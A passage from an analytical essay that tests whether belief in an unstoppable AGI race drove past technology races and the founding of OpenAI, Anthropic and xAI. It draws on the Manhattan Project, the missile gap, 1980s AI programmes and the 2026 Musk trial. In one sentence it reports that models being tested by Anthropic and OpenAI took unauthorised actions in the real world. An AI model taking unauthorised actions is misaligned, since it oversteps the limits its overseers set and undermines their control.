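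Population growth also made American expansion harder to stop than AGI would be, so on this point the expansionists of the 1840s had a better case for inevitability than the AI companies do. According to Morrison, the population of the Old Northwest, the region around the Great Lakes, grew by an average of 96 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860, and that of the slaveholding Southwest by 109 per cent. To keep Americans out of Texas, a government would have had to stop thousands of families from moving, whereas a government that wanted to stop AGI would begin with a few companies and their data centres.

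Becker told Duran that resembling a religion doesn't make the singularity wrong. The same is true of resembling manifest destiny. The United States did reach the Pacific, although it never annexed Canada or Cuba, so the precedent doesn't show that AGI will fail to arrive, or that it would be a crime. Settlers could not occupy land without taking it from the people who lived there, whereas a useful AI system could help people in many countries at once, including people nobody had consulted. It would come closer to conquest if its owners used it to dominate everyone else, and some advocates of winning the AI race expect the winner to be able to do that.

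## What did earlier technology races show about belief and fact?

In three earlier races, for the atomic bomb, the long-range missile and the AI of the 1980s, people feared that a rival would use the new technology to dominate them. Historians can now compare those fears with what the rivals were doing. They can also test whether a fear caused a decision by checking whether people voiced it beforehand, held it in private, and would probably have decided differently without it. The answer can change during a programme, because people may continue a project for reasons that played no part in starting it.

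### The German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt.

Roosevelt's first response was a committee with $6,000 for experiments. He approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. This became the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, according to *Are you really in a race?* (2022) by Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge. Belfield argues that the United States was racing nobody. German leaders decided against a similar effort in June 1942,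 the same summer that the US Army took over the American project. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same workers and raw materials.

Fear of Germany still counts as a cause of the Manhattan Project. Szilard and Einstein voiced it two years before large-scale funding began. Scientific curiosity might have justified some laboratory work, but hardly a project of that size in the middle of a war. The British report also mattered, because Roosevelt spent very little until he had evidence that a bomb would work.

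The fear was also sincere, at least among some of the scientists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project from Britain. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat wrote that he "gradually" worked out a rationale for his research. He convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. Someone who has to work out a rationale may already want to do the work, as Rotblat seems to have recognised. But he left when the rationale no longer applied, and that is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he said.

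The Allies learned the truth more than two years after the German decision. The Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe in search of German nuclear research. In November 1944, it found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that the Germans had not yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had produced one in December 1942.

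Rotblat was by then at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same article, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he not tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

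Rotblat later gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He wrote that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling this forty years later, and he had been forbidden to raise the question with them when he left. But the dates support his account, since the scientists tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when nobody could still have feared a German one.

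Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project but did not keep it going to the end. Szilard found it much easier to help start such a project than to influence it later. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but it never reached President Truman.

### What nobody could know in 1939

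Defenders of racing draw the opposite lesson from this history. They argue that nobody could know in 1939 that Germany would fail, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. A reader of Belfield's essay made this argument and said that calling the project a mistake was hindsight. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the scientists were "arguably right" given what they knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) goes further and calls them "surely right" to have led the effort in 1942.

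The argument is good, but it justifies a decision only while the uncertainty lasts. It supports what Roosevelt did in 1941, but not continuing after Strasbourg. It also assumes that the Allies had no better way to stop a German bomb. A reader of the Bulletin article pointed out that they could also win the war first or sabotage the German programme, as happened at a heavy-water plant in Norway. Neither was certain to succeed, so a cautious government might reasonably have pursued both while also building a bomb.

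People who now call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI can make the same argument about uncertainty. But an American bomb mainly endangered other countries, at least until someone else had one, whereas losing control of AGI would endanger its builder too. So a small chance that a rival is racing may not be enough to justify hurrying.

The American effort also helped create a real rival. Soviet spies stole its secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is a guess about what would have happened if no government had funded a wartime programme.

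American experts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb. They underestimated how quickly it would arrive, and some expected it to take a decade. Another reader criticised Belfield for drawing general lessons from imaginary races while barely mentioning cases like this one. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common. Nobody in the exchange knew of a study that had counted both kinds of mistake.

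### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. By the end of the year American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961, and people began to speak of a "missile gap".

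The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy their American targets, and assumed that the Soviets were building that many. Economists at the CIA then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, not ten, and the forecast was about twice what it should have been. The "bomber gap" disappeared just as Sputnik was launched, and by Kaplan's account the Air Force kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

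The evidence for the missiles was soon just as thin. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal CIA history declassified that year, describes a panel of experts who expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August they had carried out only 15. The panel decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. The agencies lowered their forecasts in an estimate approved in February 1960, but the new figures were still far too high.

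| Soviet launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' joint estimate, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's figure | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the true number. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was partly to blame. He had claimed in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts at first believed him.

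Some Americans also stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet force. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, went with Senator Stuart Symington to see the director of the CIA. Lanphier told him that the Soviets had carried out many more ICBM tests than the six the agency had counted. A committee investigated and found nothing to support this claim, but Symington, a Democrat who hoped to be president, kept warning about the missile gap. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an equally strong interest in low estimates. Other agencies dismissed the Army and Navy estimates partly for that reason, though they were the closest to the truth.

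Checking was difficult because the analysts were trying to prove that missiles were not there. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, yet nobody could find an operational launch site outside the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies had been looking in the wrong places. George Keegan, one of its intelligence officers, claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. As long as most of the country remained unphotographed, failing to find missiles could not prove him wrong.

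Satellite photographs largely settled the argument over the missile gap. The first successful CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that the missile gap was a hoax, and that summer's satellite photographs supported him. In September the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They now thought the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250. The true figure in 1963 was 91.

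The often-quoted figure of four Soviet ICBM launchers comes from later analysis. Belfield, following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, attributes it to the agencies' estimate of June 1961, but most of the agencies still thought then that there were 50 to 100. The Soviet Union had chosen to wait for a better ICBM, but it could still threaten Western Europe. It already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range.

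### What the gap changed

President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap from early on. He asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him suspicious of the missile gap too. But he would not tell Congress about the U-2 flights, so his critics thought he was complacent. John F. Kennedy attacked Eisenhower's administration over the gap in the 1960 election and won by about 113,000 votes out of 68 million. The election was so close that almost any issue could have decided it, and nobody can show that this one did.

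It is still unclear how far Kennedy believed what he said about the missile gap. According to Bird and Bird, in 1963 he asked his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had arisen. That suggests he was puzzled by it, but he had campaigned on the gap and might also have wanted an innocent explanation.

The evidence of sincere belief is better for the analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Ellsberg recalled that he and a young colleague did not join its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. RAND's analysts had little chance to learn that they were wrong, because from 1959 they received only the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles and did not know that other agencies' were lower. RAND's strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 Soviet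 missiles, while some agencies were predicting only 50.

Fear of a missile gap probably sped up the American ICBM programme, which Eisenhower had already given top priority in 1955. After the Soviet test and Sputnik, the government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley's biography of Robert McNamara, recounts that Kennedy then accelerated the Polaris submarine programme in January 1961 and again in March, to 29 submarines with 464 missiles. Fear of the gap is a less convincing explanation for the second increase, because McNamara, the defence secretary, had told reporters in February that he had found no gap.

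The link to the Minuteman missile is weaker still, because officials settled on a force of 1,000 after the gap had disappeared. All 1,000 were on alert by the end of 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. In a declassified paper published by the Office of the Historian, one official compared forces of 1,200 and 950 Minutemen. He calculated that, under favourable assumptions, the extra 250 would reduce American casualties in a nuclear war from 84.5 million to 81 million. With either force, the United States would have had well over 1,700 ballistic missiles against 1,100 Soviet launchers, so he could not have thought that America was behind.

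The belief therefore passes the test for some of the increases between 1957 and early 1961, although there were also financial and electoral reasons for them. Its influence on the final size of the Minuteman force is unproven. The build-up may also have encouraged a real race, since the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. But in 1961 American analysts had good reason to think that the Soviet Union already wanted several hundred, so it would probably have built many anyway.

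A similar mistake about AI could be harder to correct. Analysts could count launch pads in satellite images, but the engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake. A government that exaggerated its AI, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles, could lead its rivals to spend heavily to match something that did not exist.

### The AI race of the 1980s

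In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from facts and rules. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the project could give Japan the lead in computing. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine version of the book, opens with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and its advice that knowledge is power.

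John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Japan had a less aggressive motive for its Fifth Generation computer project. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that many people, including many Japanese, felt the country relied too much on imported science. He saw the project as one attempt to break the habit of copying.

This time the rival was real and announced its plans openly, but governments were competing for something that none of them would get, like the two princes who paid rival alchemists. Japan spent more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million, and its researchers built working machines that hardly anyone wanted to buy, because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised ones offered little advantage. A two-year follow-on project moved the software to standard Unix machines, and the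 institute in charge closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*.

According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a detailed history of the DARPA programme of the same name, Robert Kahn, the DARPA official behind the programme, conceived it as a source of patronage for his "professional family" of computer scientists, then developed a rationale that would give it political appeal. Its timing makes it look like a direct response to Japan instead. DARPA published its plan in October 1983, a few months after the warning from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, and spent more than $1 billion over the next ten years, according to War on the Rocks.

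DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, opens with "critical problems in defense" and the opportunity created by recent advances in AI and microelectronics. DARPA also chose applications that would appeal to each armed service. *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Roland and Shiman's book, lists an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

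Kahn's wish to support his field and the military's demand for faster computers explain Strategic Computing well enough, so fear of Japan fails the test as its cause. The fear probably made the programme easier to sell to Congress and may have increased its budget, but the size of any increase is unproven. It did not keep the programme going, since DARPA began cutting its spending on AI in the late 1980s, when the Japanese project still had years to run. In *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, Gwern judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Maas counted DARPA's turn to more practical computing as a case of restraint, but disappointment explains it at least as well.

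Japan had a clearer effect on Britain. British officials and engineers came home alarmed from a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, where the Japanese had presented their plans. The next year, a committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme. The Alvey programme began in 1983 with about £350 million for five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. Margaret Thatcher's government generally preferred to leave industry to the market, so it probably would not have paid for this without the Japanese threat. British computer firms had already been struggling against American ones for years, but that had not led to a programme on this scale.

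Belief that Japan was ahead probably led Britain to start the Alvey programme. The companies and universities that took part learned to work together and did much useful research, but British firms did not catch up with their American or Japanese competitors. When the five-year programme ended, ministers declined to pay for a successor of similar size, although Japan was still working on its fifth-generation computer project.

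## Did belief in inevitability lead people to build AGI?

Historians waited half a century for some of the secret records of the missile gap, but many of OpenAI's founding papers became public within ten years because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024. They include emails the founders exchanged before the company existed.

### An email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty best researchers, hold the technology for the world through a non-profit, and give its staff start-up-style pay if it succeeded. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation", according to *OpenAI Email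 Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a small team that would try to create "the first general AI". Musk answered "Agree on all", and they announced OpenAI on 11 December. Altman also planned a public letter about regulation, but he wanted to delay it until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it.

Altman stated his belief beforehand and in private, as the test for a real influence requires. But he was also asking Musk, who was rich and feared AI, for support, so he had a reason to choose arguments that Musk would like. Moreover, believing that nobody can stop AI gives someone a reason to build it only if they also think they can influence how it turns out.

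OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI because they feared Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, a London company that openly aimed to build general AI. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He was recalling an old quarrel in a lawsuit he hoped to win, but his emails support his account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 per cent. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". RAND's analysts had reasoned the same way about Soviet missiles. DeepMind was a real competitor, unlike the German bomb project after 1942, but it did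 not build AGI within those two or three years.

Money explains OpenAI's founding less well. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Researchers who only wanted interesting problems could have worked at Google or Facebook. Ambition is harder to rule out, because whoever built AGI first would be famous, and a person who wanted that fame would have welcomed an argument for trying. Still, the belief that AI was unstoppable and that Google was ahead best explains why the founders started a new laboratory and made it a non-profit.

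### What the trial added

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and the judge accepted the verdict. The court therefore did not rule on what the founders had wanted, but the papers and testimony show how their motives became more mixed.

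In September 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The Star's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) reports that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. He wrote the note almost two years after OpenAI began, so it is weak evidence of why he helped start it, but much better evidence that he was thinking about money when the founders discussed changing its structure.

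Musk wanted power as well as safety, if Altman's testimony is accurate. Altman said that Musk demanded total control of the for-profit company and at first suggested holding 90 per cent of the shares. According to Altman, when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, he said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Yet Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to a 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever published by Internal Tech Emails. Altman had an interest in making Musk look bad, but Musk's lawyers did not deny that he had been open to a for-profit arm.

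The race with Google also became an argument for raising money. In November 2015 Musk told his colleagues to announce a $1 billion commitment, so that they would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. In October 2020, a year after OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, Altman wrote that it could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". The founders may well have believed this, but the prospect of getting rich was also a reason to take investors' money, so the influence of the race on that decision is unproven.

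### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers needed to work with such models at an organisation that put safety first and could afford to train them. This is mainly a claim about how to do research, but it assumes that others will build the same models anyway, because otherwise Anthropic would be creating the danger it wanted to study.

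Anthropic published this explanation two years after its founding, in the month it released Claude to the public, so it can't establish the founders' original motives. A story from the trial is slightly better evidence. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described a staff meeting in February 2018 where Musk explained that he was leaving. Achiam understood that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast elsewhere because he feared someone else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him this was reckless, Musk called him a "jackass", and Amodei then gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

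Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, so he is not a neutral source on a competitor. But the trophy suggests that Amodei was worried about racing three years before he founded a company that joined the race. His concern about safety was probably sincere, and he may have concluded by 2021 that a race would happen whether or not he wanted one.

In March 2023, Musk set up xAI and signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for six months. When he launched the company in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that he did not think a pause was realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. His behavior is consistent with preferring joint restraint but expecting everyone else to race, and also with being behind and wanting his competitors to wait.

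If Achiam remembered correctly, Musk had given the same reason for racing five years earlier. In December 2018 Musk also wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Both are good signs that he believed it. But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that he had launched xAI as a for-profit company. He already owned several technology companies and had quarrelled with the people running the most famous AI company, so he might have started xAI even if he had not feared for humanity.

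### The replaceability argument

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He evidently doubted this reasoning, since he called it an excuse. When people used to ask why he pursued something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead when a problem is "technically sweet". Curiosity explains his work better than the excuse, which he came up with decades later.

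The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one, which share their first steps:

1. If I don't help to build AGI, somebody else will.
2. They will build it about as soon as I would have.
3. So my refusal would not prevent or delay any harm.
4. I may therefore take part. (The modest version stops here.)
5. I would be more careful than the person who would take my place.
6. I should therefore take part.

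Hinton had a fair case that someone else would have taken the first step without him. In 2012 he and two students, one of them Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips, and the result persuaded much of the field to adopt the method. But a group in Switzerland had won similar contests with similar networks the year before, so someone else would probably have persuaded the field within a few years. Even a delay of a few years would matter to anyone who thinks researchers need more time to learn how to control AI.

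Founders have a weaker case than Hinton, because a new company adds to the number of competitors. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of building AGI in any given year. There is an even chance that at least one succeeds within about 6.8 years. Adding a third company with the same chance shortens that to about 4.5 years. Its founders could truthfully say that someone else would have built AGI without them, but they would have brought it forward by more than two years.

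This assumes the third company brings its own money and staff. If it only hired people away from the other two, the total effort might not change, and splitting the best researchers into smaller teams could even slow the field. Fortune (2023) reported that when Musk launched xAI, he hired from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla. But companies that compete for staff also raise salaries, which gives more students a reason to enter the field. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for OpenAI's new staff. The next day, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to go higher still, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

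Companies would not compete this hard for researchers who were easy to replace. Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that AI still lacked key ideas, and that such ideas came from "top people". If he was right, one of those people could slow the field down by leaving it. A researcher can consistently believe that the best researchers determine which company builds AGI first and that some company will build it anyway. But a researcher whose employer pays her millions to speed up its work cannot assume that she has no effect on when AGI arrives.

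Rivals also react to a new competitor. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that Google seemed to be leaving Microsoft and others behind in AI, and that this was one reason for Microsoft's early interest in OpenAI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to release their own products. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent Google from controlling AGI, but their success gave Google a reason to move faster.

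Successive founders can also reuse the argument. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google. People who had become uneasy at OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after he came to distrust OpenAI. Each group could say that it was joining an existing race, but each new company also gave later founders another rival to point to. By 2023 there were four large American competitors, where Altman had seen one.

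### The case for a careful builder

The ambitious version of the replaceability argument can still hold, because a careful company might speed up the race a little but make the outcome safer, either by reaching AGI first or by changing how others behave. Suppose that AGI from the existing companies would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and AGI from a careful newcomer 15 per cent. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first and the other companies' risk stays the same, its entry lowers the overall risk to 25 per cent (two-thirds of 30 plus one-third of 15). But if the extra competition makes the other companies take less care over safety, and their risk rises above 37.5 per cent, the newcomer's entry raises the overall risk above the original 30 per cent.

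Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences its competitors. In September 2023 it published a policy tying its safety precautions to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Anthropic also put itself at some disadvantage by not releasing the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude four months later, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of such a chatbot by less than a year.

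A company at the frontier can also give officials and the public information that outsiders lack. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His admission is stronger evidence than the same statement from a campaigner. It also weakens the case for Anthropic, because a company that does not know how to make superintelligence safe can't be confident that its own version would be much safer than a rival's. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing both took unauthorised actions in the real world in 2026.

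The company's influence on policy is also disputed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, credits it with making substantial sacrifices to take bold stands. But he thought a draft AI bill that leaked from the company in 2026 was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Being the best alternative would justify preferring Anthropic to its competitors, but it would not be enough to justify founding the company. That also depends on how the competitors would have behaved without it, which nobody knows.

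### Jacob Coxon and the people who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". By his account, most staff at OpenAI had not fully taken in the dangers. He wrote that staff at Anthropic had, but that they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

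Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. But Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger and still made opposite choices, so fear of a catastrophe did not determine what either did. They disagreed about whether the race could be changed. Coxon accepted that companies were racing but not that they had to continue. He thought that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

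He also gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the race. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he said helped people justify pushing ahead. His account is useful evidence that Anthropic's staff talk about the race in private as well as in public, but he is only one person and worked there briefly.

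Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers continue because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. He was writing in a personal capacity and had no obvious reason to admit the commercial motive, so his account is more credible than a company statement, but we can't tell from it how much each motive contributes. When Marks and Coxon wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the belief that it had to keep building was also very profitable.

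The opinions of people inside the companies are a biased sample. Researchers who reject the replaceability argument are less likely to join and more likely to leave, so the remaining staff will tend to find it persuasive even if it is wrong. But leaving does not always mean rejecting the argument. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to Gizmodo, and did not clearly blame the AI race.

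Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon as a programmer, but the effect of his public resignation would be harder to undo. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that it reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's warning, although Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI. A researcher who explains in public why she is refusing may change what her colleagues, and perhaps legislators, think is possible. The replaceability argument leaves out this effect because it treats refusing only as leaving a job for someone else to fill.

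### AGI as a research goal

Belief in AGI could also influence scientists who never join a frontier company, by changing which problems seem worth studying. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, 16 researchers argue that the goal of AGI is bad for the field. They think the term makes people who want different things seem to agree. They also argue that it is so vague that researchers find it hard to say what result would prove them wrong, and that it lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposedly for everything.

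Their most useful idea is the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that has too little scientific or social merit. Their example is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers neglected it for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Deep learning recovered in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it had become widely available. Today, they argue, researchers pursue top scores on popular tests because these bring money and reputation, even when the tests are poor measures of how well a system works in practice.

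This history supports their warning about fashion, but it less clearly supports an argument against AGI. Several of the people who continued neural network research when it was unfashionable wanted to understand or reproduce general intelligence, so an ambitious goal can protect unpopular methods as well as crowd them out.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, a wider range of people choosing them, and a more even division of computing power among approaches. They admit that they cannot rule out keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. But they object that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that a careful definition could not control the hype the word now carries. The second objection is stronger, because a clear definition does little good if investors and journalists ignore it.

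The paper argues that the AGI goal distorts research but doesn't measure how much. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the range of topics in AI papers and found that it had stopped growing. It also found that papers with authors from private companies covered fewer topics than academic papers and received more attention. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needed large amounts of data and computing, and did less work on other methods and on uses such as health care. These results fit that argument, but they predate the current boom, and deep learning's practical success could explain them without any belief in AGI.

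In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 per cent of the researchers who responded put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Most respondents were academics, however, and AI companies have far more computing power than universities.

OpenAI provides a clearer example of the goal of building AGI diverting work. Its robotics team taught a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's cube, but in 2021 Zaremba, who had led the team, said he had disbanded it. He explained that OpenAI made faster progress where data was plentiful, and that robotics lacked some of what the company needed to build AGI. The lack of data might have ended the project anyway, and OpenAI later returned to robotics. But Zaremba judged the work by whether it led to AGI, and a company that wanted to build useful robots might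 have kept the team.

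## Has the story of a race changed what governments do?

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Microsoft eventually supplied the billions instead. But officials in three administrations have since cited a race with China when they funded military AI, restricted chip exports and decided how closely to supervise AI companies.

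### From China's plan to the Pentagon's budget

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence firms reacted quickly. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he told them that restricting work on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A year later Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

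The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Fear of China probably made the budget larger, but it did not start the military's interest in AI. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, three months before China published its national AI plan. A company's defence contracts also do not show that its warnings about China worked. Scale AI already had a $249 million defence contract when Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending far more on AI than the United States.

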